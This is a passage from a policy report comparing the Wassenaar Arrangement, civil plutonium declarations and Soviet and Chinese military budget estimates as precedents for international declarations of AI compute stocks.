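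The 42 members change the control lists by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Russia has done so since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes the export control groups agreed in 2024.

Members still agree on small updates. In December 2025, they revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and parachutes, and dropped certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also continued to exchange information on transfers. The next annual meeting, marking the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, was due in December 2026.

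Russia's membership also undermines the exchange of information. Members have to report refusals only when the buyer is in a non-member country, so they do not have to report refusing a sale to a Russian company. If Germany refused to sell lasers to a company in Kazakhstan because it suspected they would end up in Russia, the rules would have it send every member, including Russia, a notice with the company's name and the reason for the refusal. How members handle such cases is not public.

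The problem is practical because Russia gets many of its parts through intermediaries. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a count by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of nearly 103,000 foreign-made components in the 549 weapons that Russia used in one night's attack. The parts pass through China, Hong Kong and the UAE, but also through Türkiye. Because Türkiye is a member, the sale of a sensitive part to a Turkish middleman would not appear in the reports either.

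The United States has also pulled back. According to SIPRI, its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced contact with foreign governments in March 2025.

### Controls outside the arrangement

Governments that wanted new controls have adopted them without Russia. On 6 September 2024, the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chip technology and industrial 3D printing. Mayer Brown's *BIS Adopts Additional Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* (2024) describes these as an effort to match the controls of "like-minded countries". Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) explains that countries with comparable controls qualify for an exception to the new licensing requirements. The exception gives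 other governments a commercial reason to copy the controls.

France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden are among the countries that drew up national control lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Because the lists differed, a company could move goods to an EU country that didn't control them and export them from there. The Commission had no general power to close this loophole by itself, because the EU's common list follows international commitments, and the member states belong to Wassenaar but the Commission does not.

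The member states made the commitments anyway. On 23 May 2025, they told the Commission that they had all accepted further controls (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, 2025). The Commission adopted a new list in September, and it took effect in November. WorldECR lists quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits among the additions. Britain scheduled its own update for 16 December (Akritidis, *European Commission Revises Dual Use List*, 2025).

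These parallel controls have kept the arrangement useful as a place for discussion. SIPRI notes that members had debated controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there before governments adopted them elsewhere. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no significant effort to dismantle the existing groups in 2025. But Wassenaar's duty to report refusals covers only goods on its own lists. If Spain refused to sell a machine that only the EU list controls, the arrangement would not require it to tell Japan. Governments that agree on controls outside Wassenaar avoid the veto, but they also need to set up a new exchange of information.

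### What a compute exchange could borrow

The public control lists, which governments outside the arrangement also use, are probably Wassenaar's most useful product. Speaking as head of the secretariat, Molnár (2026) called the lists a public good in *General Debate Statement* and said that common lists build confidence between countries. According to SIPRI, even China, which is not a member, has moved its national lists closer to Wassenaar's since 2020. Governments might be able to agree on a definition of a chip even if they can't agree on how many each should have.

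However, they should not copy the existing measure of computer speed. The EU's version of the list uses "Adjusted Peak Performance", which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI developers mostly use shorter formats, so the measure would miss much of what makes an H100 useful to them. A new AI chip could even score lower than an old one if the manufacturer had given up 64-bit speed for faster 16-bit calculation.

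A compute exchange would also need a way to update its list without everyone's consent. The countries that want a new entry could start reporting on it while the others wait. Or the exchange could automatically list any new chip above a set performance threshold, so that a government could not block a chip's addition and would have to win support to remove it.

Notices of refusals would help suppliers catch resellers who try one country after another. They would be more useful for chips if members had to consult each other before approving a sale that another had refused, because a training run can make a lot of progress in the two months members now have to report such an approval. The notices could also cover refusals to rent out computing power. Sharing them between the United States and China would serve little purpose, because many of the refused buyers would be Chinese.

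Even two rivals would do well to copy Wassenaar's use of named contacts. Its members have "Vienna Points of Contact", who meet periodically to share information between the main meetings, and their licensing and enforcement officers meet once a year. A US–China exchange could name an office on each side and set a deadline for replies. If China declared 200,000 chips and American analysts had expected 300,000, they could ask whether the figure included chips in storage before treating it as a lie. In line with the 2015 advice, the contact should be a position with a trained substitute rather than one well-connected official.

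### Why a supplier club can't replace declarations

If AI chips were on Wassenaar's Sensitive List and every member reported perfectly, the other members would learn twice a year how many chips the United States had sold to non-members such as the UAE and China. The United States has the most AI compute of any country, but its reports would not cover the chips it sold to other members or those that American companies installed at home, in Texas for example.

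China, which is not a member, would not receive even this information. It applied to join in the 2000s, but members were concerned about its record of selling sensitive technology, and its interest later faded. The two sides have since moved further apart. China sponsored UN resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that criticised "undue restrictions" on technology for peaceful uses, yet it has imposed its own controls on critical minerals, which go well beyond Wassenaar's lists. SIPRI suggests that members might reconsider China's application as a small step toward common rules, but calls this highly challenging at present.

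If China joined, its export controls might improve, but the exchange would become less informative about Chinese compute. Because members report only on sales to outsiders, they would no longer have to report the chips they sold to China or the sales they refused. China could also veto additions to the lists, including any chip that the United States wanted to keep from it. Neither country would have to report the chips it already had.

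## Declarations of civil plutonium stocks

Nine governments have agreed to publish how much civil plutonium they hold each year. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel as the fuel burns. Once a reprocessing plant has separated it from the spent fuel, it can be used in new fuel or in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

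The nine countries that declare their civil plutonium stocks are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2004) traces the idea to meetings of the largest plutonium holders, which the IAEA began in December 1992. Five years later, each government sent the agency a letter attaching the same guidelines, which are not part of any treaty. The IAEA circulated the letters in March 1998 as INFCIRC/549, reprinted in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (IAEA, 1998).

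The plutonium guidelines are the closest precedent for a compute exchange between a few leading powers. Under them, nine states, including the United States and China, are asked to declare their own stocks of a material with both civil and military uses. Reporting holdings is optional under the arms Register, and Wassenaar members report on sales to non-members. Eight of the nine states reported for the end of 2024, a much higher rate than in either UN system, though they volunteered to take part and so are not a random sample.

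### Japan's declaration for 2025

The form has four lines for plutonium that is ready for use or close to it, three notes about ownership and location, and a separate part for spent fuel. Japan's Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) gives these figures, in tonnes:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separated, in stores at reprocessing plants | 3.8 | 3.8 |
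| In production at fuel factories | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| In finished but unused fuel | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Elsewhere, such as research sites | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total in Japan** | **8.6** | **9.9** |
| Foreign-owned plutonium in that total | 0 | 0 |
| Japanese-owned plutonium in other countries | 35.8 | 34.5 |
| In international shipment | 0 | 0 |
| In spent fuel | 191 | 201 |

Japan's stock at home grew because fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* records the import as 1,283 kilograms of plutonium in 32 fuel assemblies. A reader can use these figures to run the stock test described earlier for chips. Japan started the year with 8,634 kilograms, imported 1,283 and lost 5 to decay, measurement differences and waste, which gives 9,912. The published total is 9,911, a difference of one kilogram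 due to rounding.

The form is coarser than this. States round to the nearest 100 kilograms, which is why the four lines for 2025 add up to 10.0 instead of 9.9. A rounded total can be off by 50 kilograms, enough for about six bombs. States may report any smaller amount as "less than 50 kg", as Belgium did for 2024. Rounding on this scale would be harmless for chips. A hundred kilograms is about 0.2% of Japan's stock, and 0.2% of the invented state's 400,000 H100-equivalents is 800 chips, too few to reach the EU's training threshold in 90 days. The harder task would be knowing the total to within 800 chips.

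Like the data center in Abilene, a plutonium stock can be honestly described with two quite different numbers. Only some plutonium isotopes readily sustain a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. The form does not require countries to report these isotopes separately, but Japan does so voluntarily, listing 29.3 tonnes out of a total of 44.4.

### Plutonium owned in one country and stored in another

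More than three quarters of Japan's plutonium is abroad, in the British and French plants that separated it for Japanese power companies. Japan and the host countries both report it, so outsiders can compare their figures. Japan reported 21.7 tonnes in Britain at the end of 2024. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation reported 140.9 tonnes in the country, including 24.1 tonnes that are foreign-owned, in its *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*.

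The remaining 2.4 tonnes belongs to other countries. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts, attributes 1.58 tonnes of it to Italy in *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Italy isn't one of the nine, so its share appears only in the British figure. Germany is one of the nine but doesn't report the plutonium it owns abroad, which IPFM believes is less than a tonne. The form also doesn't require the names of the other countries. Outsiders can match Japan's entry only because Japan adds the names.

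Each country's main total covers the plutonium on its territory, so a reader can add up the national figures without counting anything twice. For 2024 they come to about 379 tonnes. Adding Japan's overseas plutonium would count it twice and raise the sum to 415 tonnes. The territorial total suggested earlier for chips would work the same way, but the plutonium form offers no model for the line on rented chips, because nobody can use plutonium remotely.

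Ownership can also change while the material stays where it is. IPFM's *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014) explains that Japan took ownership of 650 kilograms of German plutonium stored in Britain in April 2013. That year, Japan's stock in France fell by 1,585 kilograms, although only 901 kilograms had arrived in Japan. The difference of 684 kilograms is close to the amount Japan gained in Britain, so Japan probably gave up plutonium in France in exchange. Similarly, if an American company sold a data center in Abu Dhabi to a French one, the declared figures for compute by owner would change, but satellite images would not show the sale.

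### Japan's missing 640 kilograms

Between 9 and 12 March 2011, engineers loaded fuel containing 640 kilograms of plutonium into the third reactor at Genkai, in southern Japan. The Fukushima disaster began on 11 March, and the reactor did not restart. The fuel sat unused in the reactor for two years, and Japan left the plutonium out of its declarations for the end of 2011 and the end of 2012.

Masafumi Takubo, a member of the panel, found the gap and reported it on a nuclear information website, according to IPFM's *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014). An official at the Japan Atomic Energy Commission told The Japan Times (2014) that fuel inside a reactor was exempt from reporting. This seems to conflict with the form, which covers plutonium in unused fuel "at reactor sites or elsewhere", with no exception for fuel in the reactor.

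By then the fuel had already been removed from the reactor. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Status of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2014) recorded it in the 2013 accounts as an "increase by unloading from a reactor", which helped raise the figure for unused fuel from 1.6 to 3.1 tonnes. The report did not correct the previous year's total of 9.3 tonnes, which should have been about 9.9. Japan has since reworded the line for unused fuel to explicitly include fuel loaded into a reactor but not yet used, while Britain still uses the original wording.

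The omission came to 1.4% of Japan's declared stock. No source suggests that anyone diverted the fuel, and all nuclear material in Japan is subject to IAEA inspection. But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that the amount was enough for 80 bombs (*Japan fails to report 640 kg of unused plutonium to IAEA*, China Daily, 2014). A similar error in the invented state's declaration would omit about 5,800 chips, perhaps because officials had not counted servers waiting for a power connection. A compute form should specify whether to include chips installed but idle, or still in their boxes.

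Takubo could find the error because Japan published far more than the form requires, including a figure for each reactor. Japan now publishes less detail. In *Reference Material*, a note from a Japanese nuclear watchdog, Matsukubo complains that Japan has reported the holdings of its two main plutonium operators together since the figures for 2022. The 2026 report also gives totals for each power company, whereas the 2014 report listed individual reactors. Japan still reports every year, but outsiders would now find it harder to catch an error.

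### China's silence since 2016

China promised less than the others. Its 1997 letter committed it to statements of its plans and to figures for separated plutonium and unused fuel, but not to the estimate for spent fuel. According to IPFM's *Countries*, China first declared separated civil plutonium for the end of 2010, when it had 13.8 kilograms. By the end of 2016 it had 40.9 kilograms.

The covering letter for China's last declaration, dated 18 September 2017, is in IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). By IPFM's count, as of 2 March 2026 China had filed no declarations for the eight years since. A Japanese government table published that August lists China's figure for 2024 as "Unreported". China has given no reason. For *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery*, Al Jazeera asked the agency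 responsible and three other Chinese bodies why, but received no answer.

The last amount China declared was small, enough for about five bombs. The lack of declarations since then worries people because China has been building two large reprocessing plants in Gansu province and two fast breeder reactors in Fujian, a type that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. The US Department of Defense has said China may use those reactors to supply its nuclear build-up. In the Al Jazeera article, Nickolas Roth of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called missing declarations "a legitimate reason for concern" in a country that is producing more material.

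Kobayashi (2025), in *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings*, shows how silence affects the reading of other evidence. Kobayashi, a researcher at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo, noticed that China's estimated military plutonium had stayed at 2.9 tonnes from 2022 to 2024 while its warheads rose from 350 to 500. The extra 150 warheads would need 450–600 kilograms. He offers three explanations:

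- The plutonium estimate is out of date.
- The difference falls within the margin of error, which is 600 kilograms either way.
- China has diverted civil plutonium to weapons.

He writes that China is partly to blame for the third suspicion because it stopped reporting. But he thinks diversion would hurt China, which has promised to use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes.

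The figures Kobayashi compares give no evidence of diversion. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) makes clear that the panel's estimate covers plutonium already in weapons as well as plutonium available for them, so moving plutonium from a store into a warhead doesn't lower the total. At 3–4 kilograms each, 2.9 tonnes is enough for about 725 to 970 warheads, and the Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China may therefore need new plutonium, and the concern is that without declarations, outsiders have less information for judging whether civil plants will supply it.

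Some analysts respond to China's missing declarations with worst-case estimates. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation report estimates that, political risks aside, China's civil facilities could supply plutonium for about 100 extra warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year after that. An essay in the New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* expresses alarm about China's civil plutonium plans but finds no evidence that China intends to divert the material.

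How much should a rival read into silence? Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has begun a secret program, and that a state with such a program would stop reporting 60% of the time. The answer then depends on how often innocent states stop:

| Chance that an innocent state stops reporting | Chance of a secret program, given silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40% |
| 40% | 14% |

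Missing a year of the arms Register means little because most countries miss it. Eight missing years are much more noticeable among the nine states that declare plutonium, since they nearly always report. Even for these states, a short gap need not cause alarm, as the United States filed no plutonium declaration for 2023 but declared 49.4 tonnes the next year.

This makes it harder to recruit states to a compute exchange. A government that never joins reveals nothing by staying silent, while one that joins and later leaves may look as if it has something to hide, so cautious governments might prefer not to join. A fixed term of, say, three years would help, since a state could then decline to renew instead of leaving mid-term. The rules could also let a state suspend its reports if it gives a reason, such as a rival's failure to file.

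### How much anyone checks

Publication by the IAEA does not mean that inspectors have confirmed a figure. The agency circulates the declarations at the governments' request. Checking happens separately, through safeguards, the system of accounts, measurements and inspections that the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body, use to detect diversion. Of the 379 tonnes declared for 2024, IPFM counts about 146 under safeguards and 232 outside them:

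| Owner | Declared tonnes | Under safeguards, by IPFM's count |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 116.8 | None |
| France | 99.3 | All, by Euratom |
| Russia | 66.1 | None |
| United States | 49.4 | About 3 tonnes, by the IAEA |
| Japan | 44.4 | All |

The British entry is doubtful. According to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, the IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four British facilities that year. The two sides have also arranged for a new store at Sellafield to keep "the current quantity" of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards, so some is already safeguarded. At the end of 2023, the IAEA's agreements with the nuclear-weapon states covered 10,892 bomb-sized quantities of separated plutonium, or about 87 tonnes. The IAEA's table doesn't divide this by country, but only about 3 tonnes is American, and much of the rest is probably in Britain or France. The safeguarded share may therefore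 be higher than the panel's 39%, and experts can't easily agree even on which declarations someone has checked.

The IAEA's checks also support broader conclusions about Japan than about Britain. For 2025, the agency found no sign in Japan of diversion or of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Baker and colleagues set the same two tasks for verifying compute. In Britain, the agency inspects only the facilities it selects from those the government has offered, so it can't draw a conclusion about undeclared material or activities in the country as a whole.

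### How far the comparison carries over to chips

Each line in Britain's declaration is based on extensive bookkeeping. British law requires every holder of civil nuclear material, including more than 130 universities, research centres and small businesses, to keep accounts. In 2025, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sent the IAEA over a thousand reports containing about half a million lines of data. Site records differ in places from the reports to the IAEA because British law and the IAEA agreement require different formats.

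Much of Japan's plutonium belongs to power companies, but the government can still declare it because those companies already have to account for it. The guidelines also say that states should store more than 15 grams of separated plutonium only at reprocessing plants, fuel factories or sites the government has authorised. Few governments require anything similar for AI chips, which owners can store in any warehouse.

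A bigger difference is that plutonium declarations go out of date much more slowly than chip declarations would. Radioactive decay reduced an earlier estimate of Japan's stock by only about 0.05 tonnes (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2026), or roughly 0.1%. The most common isotope has a half-life of 24,000 years. Unless China has used the 40.9 kilograms in its 2016 declaration, almost all of it still exists, and the declaration remains a rough minimum for what China has produced. A chip declaration from 2016 would be of little use today, since the H100 did not exist until 2022. The world's declared civil plutonium grew by about 5 tonnes in 2024, just over 1%, so an annual report is easily frequent enough. For chips, a report every three or six months would be more useful.

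The guidelines also let governments leave out their weapons programs. Of the world's 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, about 140 is in weapons or available for them, and the declarations don't cover it. States also differ on when to count surplus military plutonium, so two states with identical stocks could follow the guidelines and report different totals. The United States includes its surplus, most of which is still in weapon parts. China and Russia said in 1997 that they would include such material only once they had moved it to peaceful uses.

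A civil-only declaration would be much less useful for compute than for plutonium. Moving plutonium from a power program to a weapons program takes equipment, time and, in countries under full safeguards, a way to evade inspectors. A company can switch 50,000 chips from a shopping assistant to a military model by loading different software. If states could exclude military data centers, a rival would learn the size of the declared stock but not how much more compute was available. The American and Chinese totals would therefore have to cover every AI chip in the country, with the military's share left unstated if necessary.

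## Declared and estimated military budgets: the Soviet Union and China

An outside estimate can exceed a government's declared figure for several reasons. The two may differ in scope (what they cover) or in conversion (the prices they apply to the same things). The government may be concealing something, or the estimator may be wrong. American agencies spent decades trying to distinguish these causes in the Soviet military budget, and researchers are now doing the same with China's.

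### The Soviet budget

The Soviet Union published a defence budget every year, but few people abroad believed it. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence* (Harrison, 2003) gives the published figure as 17–18 billion rubles in every year of the 1970s and early 1980s. The 1980 budget of 17.1 billion rubles was 2.8% of national output. According to a Hoover Institution history, this was less than the population spent on sugar and sweets in state shops. The United States spent 6% of a much larger economy on defence that year.

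Officials hid the rest under civilian headings. Iurii Masliukov, a former head of the Soviet planning agency, and Evgenii Glubokov later explained that the state had charged weapons and military research to the budget for the national economy, which left mostly running costs under "defence". By their account, the aim was to influence arms control, because a low figure made Moscow's repeated proposals for mutual budget cuts look sincere. This can't be the whole explanation, because Harrison finds that the gap was already large in 1960, before the proposals they describe. Still, states that expect limits do seem to report less honestly. Stalin's government also understated its military spending during the Geneva disarmament talks of the early 1930s, and it went back to fairly truthful figures once the talks had failed.

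By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to persuade the West that the Soviet Union was no threat, and the implausibly low budget figure made him harder to trust. That November the Communist Party's central committee resolved to be more open about military matters, but officials then argued for two and a half years about what to publish.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, feared that the true military budget would look like a lie. Soviet soldiers and weapons were cheap, so the total would seem too small for a country that claimed to be America's military equal. To defend it, the government would have to explain its labor costs, its material costs and the purchasing power of the ruble. Oleg Beliakov, the party's secretary for the defence industry, suggested instead looking up what share of output Western countries spent on defence and constructing a Soviet figure that was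 "not worse" and included the published 20 billion rubles.

Gorbachev announced a military budget of 77.3 billion rubles on 30 May 1989, which the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* described as nearly four times the previous figure. It met both of Beliakov's conditions, since it included the old 20.2 billion, as maintenance, construction and pensions, and came to 8.4% of national output, compared with 5.9% in the United States. An honest total could also have met these conditions, so this doesn't prove that officials made the number up.

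The old figure of 20.2 billion was false as a total, but a deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Petrovskii, had already acknowledged in August 1987 that it covered only troop maintenance and similar costs. After his statement, the same number was accurate as a partial figure.

### Counting weapons and pricing them

The CIA had long since stopped using the published figure, which a declassified CIA paper calls "patently false". It made its own estimates by what analysts call the building-block method:

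1. Use intelligence to estimate how many tanks, aircraft, soldiers and other items the Soviet Union bought or maintained in a year.
2. Price each item at what it would cost in the United States, in the dollars of a chosen year.
3. Add up the results to get a dollar total, for comparison with American forces.
4. Price the same items in rubles, using known Soviet prices or a conversion rate from dollars, to estimate the burden on the Soviet economy.

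Suppose the Soviet Union built 1,000 tanks that an American factory would have sold for $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. If analysts believe that a dollar's worth of tank costs 0.2 rubles to make, they estimate the ruble total at 200 million. If they later decide that it costs 0.4 rubles, their estimate doubles, even though the number of tanks is the same.

As the CIA cautioned, the dollar total measures the size of a force, not what the government paid for it. Conscript pay is the clearest example. Soviet officials told American reporters that low pay, equivalent to about $12 a month, partly explained why their budget was so much smaller than the American one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Announce 8% Cut in Military Spending*. A million conscripts would cost $144 million a year at that rate, but $8.4 billion at an American wage of, say, $700 a month.

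In May 1976 the CIA sharply raised its ruble estimates of Soviet military spending. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, by Noren, gives the old and new figures. Noren helped produce such estimates at the CIA and later co-wrote the agency's history of them.

| | Before the revision | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970, billion rubles | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975, billion rubles | 34 | 55–60 |
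| Yearly growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of national output | Under 8% | 11–13% |

The revision raised the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending for 1975 by 62–76%. Harrison puts the increase nearer to a doubling and cites a leaked Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, more than twice the CIA's estimate at the time. About 90% of the change came from new information about Soviet prices and costs, and very little from finding more weapons, so the agency's view of Soviet military strength stayed the same. If anything, the revision was bad news for Moscow, because the same forces were costing the economy far more than Washington had thought. Many in Congress and the Pentagon nonetheless lost confidence in the estimates, just as better technical intelligence was improving the weapons counts.

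The next error was an overestimate. The CIA kept reporting that Soviet military spending was growing by 4–5% a year. In April 1981, a large study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the decade. When analysts looked again in 1982, they found that weapons purchases had been flat since about 1975 and that total spending had slowed too. Assuming 4.5% annual growth in something that isn't growing produces an estimate that is 30% too high after six years.

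Senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the correction, which came as President Reagan's military build-up was accelerating. A later draft argued that Moscow had probably planned the slowdown, but the CIA never issued it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still put the growth of weapons purchases at 3–4% a year, while the CIA put it at 1%. The estimates differed partly because the DIA counted only 350 major weapons systems.

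### What later evidence showed

Gorbachev's announcement did not settle which estimates were right. Shortly before, the CIA and DIA had put the Soviet budget at 110–125 billion rubles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. Afterwards, CIA analysts thought the true figure for 1989 could be as high as 130–160 billion. Dmitri Steinberg, an independent researcher who questioned officials and former defence managers in Moscow, could not arrive at a figure above 133 billion.

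The main reason for doubting the 77.3 billion was subsidies. The state kept prices low for the armed forces, so that a ruble in the defence budget bought three or four times as much machinery as a ruble elsewhere. The budget recorded what the army paid, and other parts of the economy absorbed the rest. With Steinberg's upper limit as the full cost, the 1989 gap divides like this:

| Part of the total | Billion rubles | Type of gap |
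|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, construction and pensions | 20.2 | None, since the government published it |
| Weapons, research and other items | 57.1 | Scope, which officials concealed until 1987 |
| Subsidies and other hidden costs | Up to 55.7 | Mostly conversion, and very uncertain |

On these numbers, the government's new figure was about three fifths of the total. Harrison, in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, also thinks it probably covered more than half of the total. The government may not have left out the rest deliberately, because CIA analysts suspected that the Soviet administration itself didn't know the full scale of the subsidies.

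Some people thought the CIA's estimates were still far too low. The Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for higher defence spending, put the Soviet military's share of national output at 23–25% in 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. A hostile *Slavic Review* review of the CIA's history of its estimates cites a chief of the Soviet general staff who put the share at a third or more by 1991.

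One document supports the higher figures, if it is genuine. It is a photocopied report of January 1981, signed by a party official named Konoplev, which the economist Peter Wiles received unsolicited in the early 1990s. It puts Soviet military spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles. But the amounts are suspiciously neat, with exactly 40% of five years' spending going to maintenance and exactly 25% to weapons. Harrison gave the document 21 points out of 40 on four tests of authenticity, which makes it about as likely to be genuine as not.

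The estimates for 1980 therefore still range widely:

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet accounts, as redefined in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| CIA | 94 | 15% |
| DIA, upper estimate | 107 | 17% |
| Konoplev document | 165.6 | 27% |

The official Soviet budget was plainly false, but the accuracy of the CIA's estimate depends on what counts as military spending. Judged against the 1989 accounts, the CIA's figure was nearly twice the true amount, while SIPRI's, made without secret intelligence, was almost exactly right. If hidden subsidies are included, the CIA may have been close. Nobody has a complete set of Soviet accounts that would settle the question.

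### One Chinese budget, three totals

China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or $249 billion. SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion that year, 35% more. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military estimated 2024 spending at about $330–450 billion, 40–90% above that year's official figure. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the highest well-known estimate, $711 billion for 2022.

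Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China’s Defense Spending*, show how one year's spending can produce very different totals. Their figures for 2024 are:

| What the total includes | How it converts yuan to dollars | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget | Market exchange rate | 232 |
| Official budget, armed police, coast guard, pensions, construction and extra research | Market exchange rate | 333 |
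| The same items | Separate rates for pay, operations and equipment | 471 |

The highest of these figures is twice the lowest, but all of them are consistent with China having reported its official budget truthfully. Widening the scope first accounts for $101 billion of the $239 billion gap, and conversion then adds the other $138 billion. If the official budget is converted first, conversion adds $89 billion and the wider scope adds $150 billion.

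China publishes some of the extra items, such as spending on the armed police, in another part of its accounts. But Fravel and colleagues have to estimate spending on the coast guard, the extra research and some payments to military families. Their figures for the coast guard and the research total 270 billion yuan, more than a third of what they add to the official budget. If China is concealing much spending, it is likely to be in these estimated items, and an outsider's figures for them could easily be too high or too low.

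The argument over conversion is mostly about how to convert spending on wages and weapons. A yuan buys more in China than the exchange rate suggests, because many local goods and services are cheap. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate that makes the same basket of goods cost the same in both countries. In 2017 the World Bank's PPP rate was 4.2 yuan to the dollar for the whole Chinese economy and 9.3 for machinery and equipment, while the market rate was 6.8. By that measure China paid more for equipment than the market rate implies, partly because it depended on imported technology.

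The choice of conversion rate can add about $100 billion. At 4.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2.4 trillion yuan that Fravel and colleagues count would be worth $570 billion instead of $471 billion. It would reach $700 billion only if all of it were converted at about 3.4 yuan to the dollar.

Peter Robertson, an economist whose work underlies some of the high estimates, calculated a rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar for military labor. Fravel and colleagues compare actual pay instead. A junior American sergeant earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese one about 7,300 yuan, which suggests a rate of 2.7. At Robertson's rate, the Chinese sergeant's pay would count as nearly $6,100, more than twice the American's, which is hard to defend unless the Chinese sergeant is also twice as productive.

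The lower estimate also has weaknesses. Fravel and colleagues convert the extra research spending at the market rate, even though Chinese engineers also earn less than American ones. The World Bank's equipment rate covers machinery in general, so it may overstate the cost of equipment that China mass-produces at home, such as ships. Changing either choice would raise the total, though probably not to $700 billion. Fravel and colleagues also compare that figure with China's weapons, which reverses the building-block method. They point out that China has fewer modern fighter aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect from spending on that scale.

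Fravel and colleagues mainly object that some of the high estimates count a wider range of spending for only one country. A 2020 Heritage Foundation study removed research from the American budget but added it to China's, and concluded that China spent 87% as much as the United States. A bill in Congress would similarly have counted "military-civil fusion" spending for China but not for the US. Fravel and colleagues also counted veterans' benefits and homeland security in the American total, and put China's spending at 36–38% of the US level. Comparing the same $471 billion estimate for China with the Pentagon's $825 billion budget alone would have given 57%.

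Beaver (2024) writes for the same foundation, which takes a more alarmed view of China's spending. In *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, he sees the debates over Soviet spending being repeated over China's, and he wants the US government to train economists to estimate China's spending as the CIA did the Soviet Union's. Their work would help with the items that Fravel and colleagues have to guess. The Soviet case suggests that the dispute would continue, since the CIA twice had to revise its figures heavily despite having analysts, satellites and decades of practice.

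### When the trend is more reliable than the level

A rival can learn how fast spending is growing from a false total if it is false by the same proportion each year. This may be true of China's official figures. The official budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, and SIPRI's much higher estimate rose by 7.4% after inflation, which has been low in China. SIPRI also estimates that spending has risen for 31 years in a row. An analyst who knew only the official figures would underestimate China's spending but would be right that it was growing steadily and fast.

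The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders use official figures to build their estimates. Fravel and colleagues, for instance, estimate hidden spending partly from its usual ratio to the official budget. If China suddenly moved more spending off the books, such an estimate could miss it.

That is roughly what the Soviet Union did. These are its published budgets beside the totals that officials released later:

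| Year | Published at the time, billion rubles | Released later, billion rubles | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 9.3 | 15.3 | 61% |
| 1980 | 17.1 | 48.9 | 35% |
| 1989 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 26% |

Over these 29 years the published budget doubled, while the later figures show a fivefold rise, so the published trend was badly misleading. One warning sign was that the published budget barely changed in the 1970s while the economy and the armed forces both grew.

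The same thing could happen with compute. Suppose a state declares 400,000 H100-equivalents one year and 440,000 the next, but leaves out its military data centers, which grow from 100,000 to 300,000. Its declared total rises by 10% and its real total by 48%. A rival might notice if the state's chip imports or data center power use grew much faster than its declared compute.

### Reading a gap in declared compute

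Disagreements about scope should be easier to settle for chips than for budgets, if both sides apply the same definition to both countries. The invented state has 400,000 H100-equivalents, of which its government owns 30,000. A rival with the same hardware would conclude that it was behind by about 13 to one if it counted every chip in the other country but only government chips at home.

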